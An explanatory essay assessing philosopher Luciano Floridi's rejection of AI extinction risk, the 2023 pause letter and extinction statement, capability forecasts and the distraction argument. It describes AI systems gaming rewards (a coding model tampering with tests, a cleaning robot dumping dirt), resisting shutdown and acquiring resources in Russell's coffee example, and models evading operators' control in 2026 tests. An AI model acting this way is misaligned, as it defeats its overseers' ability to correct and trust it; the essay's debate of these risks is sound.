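# Luciano Floridi and the Yale Digital Ethics Center on claims that AI could cause human extinction

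## Who is Luciano Floridi, and which claims about AI and extinction does he reject?

Luciano Floridi is an Italian and British philosopher of information and the founding director of the Digital Ethics Center at Yale University. Since 2015 he has argued that superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at almost every cognitive task, is science fiction, and that fear of it distracts from harms people already suffer. His opponents include some of the scientists who built modern AI, who think it could cause human extinction. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public warning about that risk.

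### Career and the Yale center

Born in Rome in 1964, Floridi trained as a historian of philosophy at La Sapienza and took his doctorate at Warwick in 1990. He spent most of the next three decades at Oxford, and held a chair at the University of Hertfordshire from 2008 to 2013. He became known for his work on the philosophy of information, the study of what information is, how it becomes knowledge, and what duties come with living among so much of it. He says on his *Press* page that he has published more than 300 works.

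In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), Floridi placed the computing pioneer Alan Turing in a line with Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. In his account, Copernicus displaced humans from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the centre of the animal kingdom, and Freud from the centre of rationality. After Turing, Floridi holds, people are no longer the only smart agents in the "infosphere", his word for the environment of information they share with digital systems. He has therefore long assumed that machines will outperform people at more and more tasks. He calls this agency without intelligence, because AI acts successfully without understanding anything.

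In his 2015 article on superintelligence, Floridi disclosed that he sat on Google's advisory council on the right to be forgotten. In June 2018 he joined the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, whose 52 members came from universities, civil society and industry. Exeter College reported in *Professor Luciano Floridi appointed to the EU Commission High-Level Expert Group* (2018) that the group's task was to support the European AI strategy and draft policy recommendations.

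Floridi moved to Yale in 2023. At the time, he directed the Digital Ethics Lab at the Oxford Internet Institute and held a second professorship in Bologna, according to Exeter College's *Professor Luciano Floridi to lead Digital Ethics Center at Yale University* (2023). By that April he was already inviting applications, in *Jobs at Yale* (2023), from researchers who would study the "Governance, Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications" (GELSI) of digital technologies. A year later, he described the center's mission in almost the same words in Yale Daily News' *New workshop series on digital ethics sparks multidisciplinary interest* (2024).

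The center started with five researchers, three international fellows and two undergraduate assistants besides Floridi, according to *Yale establishes new Digital Ethics Center under Italian philosopher* in the Yale Daily News. Its first projects covered the law and ethics of chips for neural interfaces and national control of digital infrastructure. Floridi told the newspaper that he sometimes describes himself as "the town's dentist", who tells people to floss before it is too late. The comparison fits the center's remit, which is to find problems in digital technology while they are still easy to fix.

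Floridi made his arguments about extinction under his own name, in articles and interviews, and he made the first of them eight years before the center was founded. They are not evidence of what his colleagues at Yale think.

### The terms of the dispute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, as would happen if people survived under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. Floridi uses the phrase more loosely. In an interview with Vilaça, Karasinski and Candiotto (2024), in *Reflections on the future of artificial intelligence*, he applied it to the lack of clean water among 800 million people, which is a catastrophe for them but does not threaten the species.

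Superintelligence, as defined above, depends on performance. A machine that planned, argued and invented better than every human being would qualify, whether or not it was conscious or understood anything. Floridi more often uses the term "true AI", by which he means a machine that really thinks, like the computer HAL in the film *2001*. A machine could be superintelligent without being true AI, so some of the disagreement depends on which of the two a writer means.

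The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Floridi (2022) quotes the passage in full in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* and treats it as the computer-age version of the fear of the Golem.

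Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should count heavily, or most, in deciding what we do now. Much of the case for it is arithmetic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that the Earth could still support at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) would be worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation.

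The case for taking extinction by AI seriously, however, does not depend on longtermism or, strictly, on an intelligence explosion. Its best-known statements are Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. (Floridi cites both in a footnote and recommends a critical review of them.) The argument starts from the fact that developers train a modern AI by rewarding whatever scores well, instead of writing out its goals line by line. The system ends up disposed to do what earned the reward, which may differ from what its makers wanted. For example, a coding model that earns reward when its program passes a set of tests can learn to tamper with the tests.

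This is a nuisance in a weak system, but it could be much worse in one that plans better than its makers, because nearly any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. Russell's example is a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone shuts it down, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even without a survival instinct or malice. By the same reasoning, it has grounds to preserve its goals and to acquire money, computing power and influence. If such a system also outmatched people at persuasion, hacking and strategy, they might find out too late that they could not correct it, and their deaths might be a side effect of something else it was doing.

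The argument could fail at several steps, since training may not produce systems with stable goals, capability may level off, and people may catch the failures while they are still small. Its proponents disagree widely about the odds. But someone who sees a few percent chance that every step holds has a strong reason to worry, even if they care only about people now alive.

### The two documents of 2023

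That case reached a mass audience in the spring of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and a stronger model, GPT-4, in mid-March. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter (the "pause letter") asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. Meanwhile, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and policymakers would set up regulators, auditing and liability rules.

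The letter's reasons included propaganda, job losses and the loss of control over civilisation. Its closest reference to extinction was a question about whether to build nonhuman minds that might one day replace us. The signatories included Russell; Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Well over 30,000 others signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

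The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence extinction statement on 30 May 2023. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Russell signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who had just left Google, joined them. The heads of the three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed, though none of them had signed the pause letter.

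The letter made a costly demand of particular companies, with a deadline, and contained comparatively little about extinction. The statement named extinction outright but made no specific demands, so a laboratory head could sign it and still start a larger training run. Floridi saw the involvement of people who profit from AI, especially Musk, as a sign of hypocrisy.

### What Floridi rejects, and what he grants

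In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), Floridi rejects three "dogmas" held by people he calls Singularitarians: that some form of superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it, and that a primary responsibility of the present generation is to make sure it either never arrives or is benign.

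Floridi concedes more than the tone of the article suggests. He accepts that a superintelligence is logically possible and that if one did appear, "we would be in deep trouble". But he denies that anyone has a reason to expect one. The disagreement is therefore far more about probability than about stakes, so evidence could shift it.

The 2022 version changed the first dogma to the belief that superintelligence is "likely or at least not impossible". This looser wording covers many more people. Read literally, it includes Floridi, who had said that true AI was not logically impossible. His main objection is to the claim that superintelligence is likely.

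The third dogma also fits the extinction statement poorly. A person can class AI with pandemics and nuclear war without thinking it is the greatest of these risks, and the statement gives no date or forecast. Floridi's description therefore fits some of his opponents, but it hardly fits a signatory who puts the danger at five percent and also gives money for malaria nets.

Floridi also criticizes people he calls AItheists, who hold that true machine intelligence is impossible. They argue that computers only manipulate symbols, that symbol manipulation is not thought, and that there is therefore nothing to discuss. Floridi shares most of their premises but objects to the conclusion that there is nothing to discuss, because people who draw it treat computers as little more than better typewriters and overlook how far the digital revolution has changed work, politics, war and friendship. His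 example of an AItheist is the philosopher John Searle, who had reviewed *The Fourth Revolution* and accused him of believing in true AI.

### From 2015 to the autumn of 2026

The exchange with Searle and a series of warnings from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Musk prompted the 2015 article, which ran in the spring issue of the American Philosophical Association's newsletter on philosophy and computers. Floridi wrote that he used to find the subject only funny, but that such endorsements had turned a joke into a real concern.

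In 2016 he wrote for wider audiences, first in an opinion piece in the *Financial Times* and then in the essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* in the online magazine *Aeon*. In a reply published on 1 February that year, The Next Web (2016) asked why he considered the fears of so many experts immaterial. The 2022 article for an Italian journal of labour law is a reworked version of the *Aeon* essay.

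After ChatGPT came out, Floridi was asked to comment on language models, and in June 2023 he wrote about them for the magazine *Letras Libres* (Floridi, 2023). In an interview published in 2024, Vilaça and two other Brazilian philosophers asked him whether generative AI had changed his mind about the dogmas. It had not, and he thought the problem had become worse. In 2025 Mondadori published *La differenza fondamentale*, a book of his revised earlier papers. In the preface to the Spanish edition, *Esto no es inteligencia*, Floridi (2026) leaves hypothetical scenarios to futurologists, whom he calls "our new astrologers".

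By then the scenarios had become a central political issue. On 5 September 2026 the Argentine newspaper *Perfil* published *No debemos intentar frenar la IA*, an interview by Fontevecchia (2026) whose title gives Floridi's advice not to try to slow AI down. *Luciano Floridi*, an interview for ISSNAF, a foundation of Italian scholars in North America, is dated 10 September. The same month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) described a surge in public attention to the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than ten percent, though he judged current models low-risk.

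President Trump called such fears a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported, but by early November he had softened and said he did not mind guardrails, according to Reuters. Floridi kept to his position. Italpress' *IA, Floridi "Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa* (2026) reported that in New York on 10 November he spoke of a "good fear" of AI as an extremely powerful tool, and listed the real fears as who controls what, the data, and the environmental impact. On 3 December a Brazilian institute posted another interview, in Portuguese, titled *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação*, which its site credits to Fernandes Garcia (2026). In the headline, Floridi attributes the theory of an AI apocalypse to disinformation, propaganda, vested interests and greed.

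## Why does Floridi think superintelligence is implausible, and does the argument hold?

In his 2015 and 2016 articles, Floridi argues that nobody has given a good reason to expect a thinking machine. Since then he has relied more on the claim that existing machines succeed at their tasks without thinking. This later claim is better supported, but it makes his conclusion about superintelligence harder to defend.

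### The argument of 2015 and 2016

Put in order, the early argument runs roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence is logically possible, since the idea contains no contradiction.
2. Logical possibility gives nobody a reason to expect something. A reason would have to come from science, in the form of some route from present computers to a machine that thinks.
3. Every present computer is a version of the Turing machine, the mathematical model that sets the limits of what computers can calculate. It manipulates symbols by rules and has no mental life.
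4. Nobody knows how to begin building a machine that does have one, partly because we understand so little about our own brains.
5. Faster chips do not bring such a machine closer, because computing power is not intelligence and exponential growth can level off.
6. True AI is therefore "utterly implausible", and nobody needs to worry about a superintelligence.

Floridi made the points about possibility and the brain in 2015. He added the point about computing power in his 2016 *Financial Times* column, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. He wrote that his robot vacuum cleaner will clean the floor better and better, but will never book itself a holiday with his credit card.

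If the argument works, all three dogmas of the Singularitarians fail, because the danger of domination and the duty to prevent it both depend on superintelligence being a real possibility. The AItheists also accept the step about Turing machines and disagree with Floridi only about what follows from it.

Floridi has good grounds for saying that logical possibility alone is no reason to believe or worry about something. Neither "I could be sick tomorrow" nor "I could be a butterfly" contains a contradiction, but only the first is worrying when someone who already feels unwell says it. In 2022 Floridi borrowed an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell: nobody can disprove that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to see, is orbiting the sun, but that is no reason to believe in it.

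The Next Web's *Just because robots can’t enslave us today* (2016), which attacks Floridi by name, is open to this objection. It is an opinion piece, and its main argument is that something may still happen even though it hasn't happened yet. The writer rightly notes that Floridi illustrated the lack of progress with a single silly answer from a chatbot in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, although the same program had earned 107 out of 120 points for relevance, correctness and clarity. But the writer also fears a "self-conscious machine", and so shares Floridi's assumption that the danger depends on a machine becoming conscious.

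The step about growth is weaker. Floridi quotes a spoof from *The Economist*, which projects that because American turkeys went from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30, they will dwarf the planet within 6,000 years. He says real growth often follows an S-shaped curve. That is true, but the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so nobody can tell from it where growth will level off. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections to AI safety research, replies that limits on self-improvement do not prevent the danger if they lie above human level.

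Floridi also compares present AI to climbing a tree to reach the moon, since the climb can go no further than the top of the tree. He credits the comparison to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) call a similar comparison unhelpful and suggest asking doubters to prove that superintelligence could never arise, but this wrongly puts the burden of proof on the doubters. A better reply is that nobody can tell whether present AI is a step towards superintelligence without knowing what intelligence requires, and by Floridi's own account nobody knows that.

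### Agency without intelligence

Floridi's later argument starts from existing AI systems. He counts something as an agent if it acts on the world, learns from the results and can change its own rules. A river acts on the world when it carves a valley, but it learns nothing from doing so. He holds that AI meets all three conditions yet understands no more than a river does. Until recently, anything that could act this well had at least the mind of a sheepdog. He told ISSNAF in September 2026 that AI's success is a "divorce" between completing a task and having the intelligence a human would need for it.

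Floridi's favourite illustration is the dishwasher. A visitor who finds clean plates in his kitchen cannot tell whether he or the machine washed them, and would be wrong to infer that the two work alike. In a conversation that Public Seminar published in 2025, he added the example of an AI assembling a million-piece jigsaw of Raphael's *School of Athens* while a person watches from the other side of a transparent screen. The AI works from the back, where every piece is white, and only tests which shapes fit together. The person sees sky, columns and philosophers appear in the right places and wrongly assumes that the AI knows what it is depicting.

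Another of his examples is a chess program that can beat anybody. If the fire alarm goes off, a human player leaves the building, but the program keeps playing until it burns.

Floridi thinks machines like these succeed because people have rebuilt the world around them, which he calls "enveloping" the world. Carmakers, for example, build factories in which robots cannot easily go wrong. A driverless car similarly needs painted lines, maps and satellites.

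All this fits the history of AI well, but it undermines the earlier step about the brain. If machines can generally match human results by another route, as a dishwasher cleans plates without copying the hand, then we don't need to know how brains work to outperform them. Floridi objects elsewhere that nature made brains, but that doesn't mean we can, any more than we can make a solar system. On his own account, though, engineers don't have to make a brain to match what it does.

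The chess program is an odd example if the aim is to reassure. It fails to leave the burning building because it has only one skill, and a system with more skills and a connection to the alarm could do better. A machine that pursues its goal during a fire, with no regard for anyone inside, is also a small-scale example of what Stuart Russell fears.

### Three claims that Floridi runs together

Floridi often treats three claims as one: that present AI understands nothing, that no superintelligence is coming, and that a system without understanding cannot threaten humanity. The clearest example is from 2015, when he explained that a computer differs from a person in the same way a dishwasher does, and concluded "that any apocalyptic vision of AI is just silly". In 2022 he drew nearly the same conclusion right after describing AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of a game and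 taught itself to play better than any human.

Philosophers dispute whether present AI understands anything, but the case for worrying does not depend on who is right. Even if present AI understands nothing, that rules out superintelligence only if outperforming people at almost every cognitive task requires understanding. Floridi's account of AI as agency without intelligence implies that outperforming people often doesn't. He wrote in 2016 that machines can "outsmart us, outperform us and replace us" in more and more tasks, and by 2022 he expected some of those tasks to be beyond human ability. To show that AI will stop short of superintelligence, he would need to identify some cognitive work that cannot be done without understanding, and explain why. He comes closest with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which.

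Floridi also argues that present technology has the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and that adding any number of zeros still gives zero. This may be right about understanding, but it is plainly wrong about performance, since present technology can translate a contract, which no abacus can do.

The step to the third claim fails too. Even if no superintelligence is coming, a lesser system that understands nothing could do enormous damage if enough depended on it. Floridi's *Should we be afraid of AI?* gives a small example in Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew 16 hours later because it had begun to praise Hitler. Floridi takes this as proof that Tay was stupid, since it had just absorbed its users' messages. It was stupid, but it also did something its makers neither wanted nor foresaw. The harm stayed small because Tay could only talk and Microsoft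 could switch it off.

### The reply from capability

The main reply to Floridi is that a system's danger depends on what it can do, regardless of what it understands. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) set out the argument about goals and control from Bostrom's and Russell's books, premise by premise. The argument relies on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. Its conclusion is that it is possible to build an AI that threatens humanity's existence.

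This argument does not involve consciousness. "Intelligence" here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, all of which Floridi could classify as agency. In Russell's example, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it finds a very fast catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The machine has no wish to suffocate anyone, and it would be just as deadly without any wishes.

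Russell, like Floridi, uses a vacuum cleaner as an example. He and Peter Norvig, his co-author on a standard AI textbook, imagine a cleaning robot that is scored on the amount of dirt it picks up. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and pick it up again, which defeats its owner's purpose even though the robot never wants a holiday.

Vold and Harris add that the system may not need to be superintelligent either. A narrower one could be enough if it controlled something as important as military decisions. Yampolskiy likewise holds that the risk does not depend on whether the machine is conscious. He also quotes Russell's comparison of some AI researchers to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and promises the passengers that the fuel will run out first. The comparison is a good answer to people who are building advanced AI while denying that it can succeed, but Floridi is not building it.

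These replies address the sceptical view in general. Bostrom's book came out before Floridi's 2015 article, and Russell mostly answers objections from AI researchers. Neither Vold and Harris nor Yampolskiy's 2021 survey mentions Floridi. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy do cite him, but for a warning that AI could split societies into haves and "never-will-haves".

Vold and Harris concede that an AI would seem to need something like consciousness to turn on humanity out of malice, and they think nobody is close to building that. So if Floridi is right about understanding, we can rule out a malicious AI, but not a machine that uses up the oxygen without malice.

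### Floridi's best answer

Floridi could accept all of this and still see no reason to worry. Vold and Harris conclude only that a dangerous AI is possible, which Floridi himself has said since 2015, and the teapot comparison is a fair answer to a claim of mere possibility. They describe the risk as "(very) low probability" and admit that the best-known scenarios are "bemusing", a word they take from a critical review that Floridi recommends.

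Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss does not help either, as Yampolskiy does when he weighs the probability against "the infinite value of the Universe". Floridi could reply that, by the same reasoning, everyone should carry a wooden stake in case they meet a vampire. Even Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy find this kind of wager unconvincing.

His remarks on enveloping suggest an answer that is stronger because it concerns capability itself. If AI succeeds where people have adapted the environment to it, its record there is a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere. A chess program is unbeatable on 64 squares, but a system that escaped human control would have to cope with a world that nobody had arranged for it, and with people trying to stop it. Anyone who argues from test scores to human extinction has to explain why the skill would carry over.

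But people keep adapting more of the world to AI. "We are digitising the world to fit AI", Floridi told ISSNAF, and he thinks people could choose not to. As long as they continue, a machine that understands nothing can reach more and more of what human life depends on. Yampolskiy points out that a system with an internet connection could hire people, spend digital money and perhaps order synthetic DNA. It would not need a body or much knowledge of the world beyond the network.

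### Forecasts and results

Whether the possibility deserves attention therefore depends on how fast AI capability is growing, and Floridi's record on that question is mixed. In 2015 he promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the Loebner Prize's gold medal by passing the Turing test before 16 July 2018, and none did. In 2022 he still called the test "a really, very low bar" that no AI had cleared, and wrote that programs were still using tricks from the 1960s and failing.

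ChatGPT came out a few months later. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran the Turing test with five-minute conversations. When they told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. This does not refute Floridi, who had always said that passing was necessary for intelligence but not sufficient, just as passing a driving test does not guarantee a safe driver. But he can no longer cite failures on the test, which had been his main sign that AI was getting nowhere.

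His examples have also dated. The silly answer in his 2016 column was to this question: if a car could not fit in a parking space because "it" was too small, what was too small? The program replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Today's chatbots answer correctly. In the Public Seminar conversation, Floridi recommended laughing at the singularity rather than debating it, for instance by showing how AI struggles with simple tasks, but such examples often go out of date.

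His general forecast has done much better. He said that machines would take over more and more tasks without understanding them, and they have, at a speed he did not predict. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025 this "time horizon" was about one hour. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that growth continued, roughly tenfold each year, models would reach a month of skilled work, about 170 hours, in less than ten months. Floridi's point about turkeys is a reason to be careful with that projection, though there is no sign yet of growth slowing.

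Mathematics is a harder test for Floridi, since people have long treated proof as the clearest case of understanding. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the school method takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps. Over decades, mathematicians lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The system proved both that a method this fast exists and that no method can be faster. Many experts had expected the answer to be 2, so the system can't have reached 9/4 by repeating what they believed.

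Floridi could fairly say that both results come from inside the envelope. METR's tasks are largely software tasks with checkable answers, and mathematics is a highly orderly environment. OpenAI even had the exponent verified by Lean, a program that checks proofs by applying rules to symbols without understanding them. But METR also finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. And if rule-following can settle a question that specialists could not settle for decades, it is much harder to name the intellectual work that rule-following cannot do.

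### What could still count against the thesis?

Floridi's view already accommodates results like this. In September 2026 he told ISSNAF that AI systems "do advanced maths", write sonnets and draft holiday budgets, all "without understanding anything whatsoever". But if a proof doesn't count as evidence of understanding, it is hard to see what kind of performance would.

That need not be a flaw. Floridi's claim is about how a machine gets its results, so the evidence would have to come from inside the machine. In the jigsaw analogy, this would mean finding out whether the pieces really are blank to the machine. Many current systems take in images, including their colours. Floridi might answer that a colour is only another number to these systems, but he would then need to explain why signals passing between neurons are any different.

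Floridi complained in 2022 that no evidence could refute the Singularitarians, and said he would change his mind if something in present or foreseeable computer science made ultraintelligence "even remotely plausible". If he means a machine with a mind, no test score will ever meet that condition. If he means a machine that outperforms people at almost every cognitive task, then a time horizon that grows tenfold in a year looks like the kind of evidence he asked for, though it falls well short of proof. He remarked in the same article that defining thinking as successful data processing turns the dispute into "a linguistic debate". That is a fair point about the word "thinking", but whether people can keep control of such a machine doesn't depend on how the word is defined.

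If Floridi's argument is read as a claim about performance, he could still turn out to be right. METR's curve might flatten, or models might keep failing for years at tasks that nobody has structured for them. If models instead improve steadily in unfamiliar and messy settings, little of his case will remain except the claim about understanding. To judge whether a system without understanding can be dangerous, researchers should watch whether such systems evade the control of the people who run them, as several did during security tests in the summer of 2026.

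## Does talk of extinction distract from present harm, as Floridi says?

Floridi also makes two objections to the warnings that don't depend directly on what machines can do. He questions the motives of the people who give them, and he argues that attention to extinction takes attention from harms already happening (the distraction argument).

### What Floridi said about the warnings of 2023

On 19 October 2023, Paola Cantarini asked Floridi about the pause letter in an interview (*Entrevista com Prof. Luciano Floridi, por Paola Cantarini*). He answered that the people behind it were naive at best and manipulative at worst. He compared them to someone who warns about zombies during a pandemic. The pandemic then seems minor, because zombies would mean the end of everybody.

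Floridi expected some people to dismiss all talk of AI risk as rubbish and stop worrying, and others to worry about the wrong thing. Meanwhile, software with no intelligence would go on determining who gets a mortgage and which news people see.

Floridi objected on more scientific grounds in an interview with three Brazilian philosophers, published in 2024. He said the claims come with no experiments, margin of error or timeline, only the thought that "it could happen one day". He also blamed a "very Californian-oriented" culture of worrying about a machine takeover while 800 million people lack clean water, which he called the real existential risk.

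Floridi does not seem to have commented on the extinction statement. His scientific complaint fits the statement well, since it contains no number or date, but fits the wider debate less well. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than ten percent. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on extinction, any more than on nuclear war, but researchers can test for steps toward it, such as a model resisting being switched off. Still, Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and Floridi is right that nobody can attach a scientific margin of error to it.

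### The argument from motive

Floridi said of the people who now spread the warnings, "They make money out of it, or they run big research labs". He also counted power, visibility and fame among their rewards. His main example is Musk, who signed the pause letter and, by Floridi's account, was buying the technology for his own AI company within days. Musk had already registered the company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks before the letter came out.

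Floridi also told Cantarini that OpenAI had promoted the letter. This appears to be a mistake. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, signed only the extinction statement, so Floridi may have confused the two documents.

Musk's conduct is a good reason not to rely on his word about AI risk, but it is little evidence about the risk itself. Someone who believes AI is dangerous may still want to build it if they expect others to build it anyway and take less care. AI companies often defend themselves this way, and the defence is consistent, though convenient for them.

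By 2026 Floridi had widened the charge. He told ISSNAF that enthusiasts and prophets of doom look like opponents but work as allies, because both assume that AI is an intelligence on its way to surpassing us. In his view, they differ only in whether they sell it as salvation or apocalypse. He said he had first argued this in a February 2020 column for *la Repubblica*'s weekly magazine. The description fits some heads of AI laboratories, who promise cures for disease and warn of extinction in the same speech. But their shared assumption could still be true, and judging it requires evidence about AI's capabilities.

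The harshest version of this criticism is the headline of Instituto Humanitas Unisinos' *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* ("The theory of the AI apocalypse is the sum of disinformation, propaganda"), an interview by Patricia Fernández de Lis from December 2026. In 2023 Floridi had allowed that the people who warn of extinction might merely be naive. Describing the theory as a product of propaganda and greed leaves much less room for honest error.

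The charge is hard to reconcile with the actions of people who left jobs or risked money to give their warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Yoshua Bengio's case is less clear. He has no commercial product to sell, and his warnings imply that his life's work may end in disaster, but he also runs a nonprofit that raises money for safer AI.

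Floridi could answer that all of them gained visibility, which is on his list of rewards, but that argument would apply to nearly everyone who speaks in public, including him. He sat on an advisory council for Google, as he disclosed in 2015. He directs a research centre that studies the present harms of digital technology, and such a centre matters more when people think those harms are the urgent ones. In 2020 he blamed futurology on "the curse of the airport bestseller", but he also sells books, and his latest has won an international prize.

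Commercial interests can also favour Floridi's side. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) points out that powerful industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers of their products. It also lists Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, among those who wanted attention to stay on current problems. Meta was building large models at the time and stood to lose a lot from a pause in AI development.

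None of this is a reason to think Floridi is insincere or wrong. His arguments about capability, like his opponents' arguments, should be judged on their merits.

### The distraction argument in premises

Floridi has not set out the distraction argument step by step, but it seems to need these premises:

1. AI systems already do serious harm.
2. Public attention, research money and lawmakers' time are limited.
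3. Talk of extinction uses up some of what would otherwise go to the present harms.
4. Extinction by AI is not a real prospect, so the talk brings nothing useful in return.

It follows that talk of extinction does more harm than good. Few people dispute the first two premises. The third is a factual claim that researchers can at least partly test. The fourth repeats the claim about superintelligence, and the argument fails without it. If zombies were coming, it would be sensible to warn people about them during a pandemic, even if the warning took some attention from the pandemic.

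Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a different version of the argument. They took it from the press, including an editorial in *Nature* and remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, and they do not attribute it to Floridi. The first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from real harm today.

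For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harm. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry about extinction. Companies have also had to respond to present failures. When Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, Google's chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

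Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data could help people today without reducing the risk of extinction.

Their evidence mostly shows that present harms kept getting attention after 2023. Floridi could reply that they would have got more if nobody had talked about extinction, and nobody can observe that directly. The worry about catastrophe lost in California, where the bill was vetoed, but legislators had still spent months on it. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. This would count against the paper under Floridi's argument from motive, but readers can check the paper's reasoning for themselves, and *Ethics and Information Technology* published a peer-reviewed version in March 2026.

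Floridi's experience supports their conclusion. He told ISSNAF that the European Commission's expert group spent its time on biased systems, who is responsible for their mistakes, and how to manage data. "Nobody needed a rogue superintelligence to fill the agenda", he said. The group started four years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, and the book evidently hadn't stopped it from discussing those subjects. But extinction was a fringe topic in politics then. By November 2023, the British government was giving it a prominent place at an international summit on AI safety.

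### Why a dramatic danger might win

Simeone's *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (2022), a close reading of Floridi and Bostrom, offers one explanation of how a remote danger could crowd out a near one. It borrows the idea of "slow violence" from Rob Nixon, a scholar of environmental writing. Slow violence is harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, so that people hardly recognise it as violence. Polluted water is a typical case. Bostrom's most dramatic scenario, in which a machine overtakes humanity within an hour or two, makes a far better story than this kind of gradual harm.

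Simeone thinks Floridi is trying to draw attention back to harms that happen slowly. In a 2020 article, Floridi complained that people who rank AI above every other danger write "as if most of humanity did not live in misery and suffering".

Simeone also finds that Floridi thinks a danger deserves attention only if it is plausible, while for Bostrom it is enough that it is possible. This is a little unfair to Bostrom. In a passage Simeone quotes, Bostrom defends giving probabilities, arguing that refusing to give them only hides the uncertainty. Both men object to sensationalism, and Bostrom complains about "those inane Terminator pictures".

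### What the survey experiments found

If dramatic stories crowd out dull ones, people who have just read about extinction should care less about bias or job losses. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology and preregistered their hypotheses.

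One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Participants in the later studies also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

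The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. In both studies that used a five-point scale, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by about a quarter of a point. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

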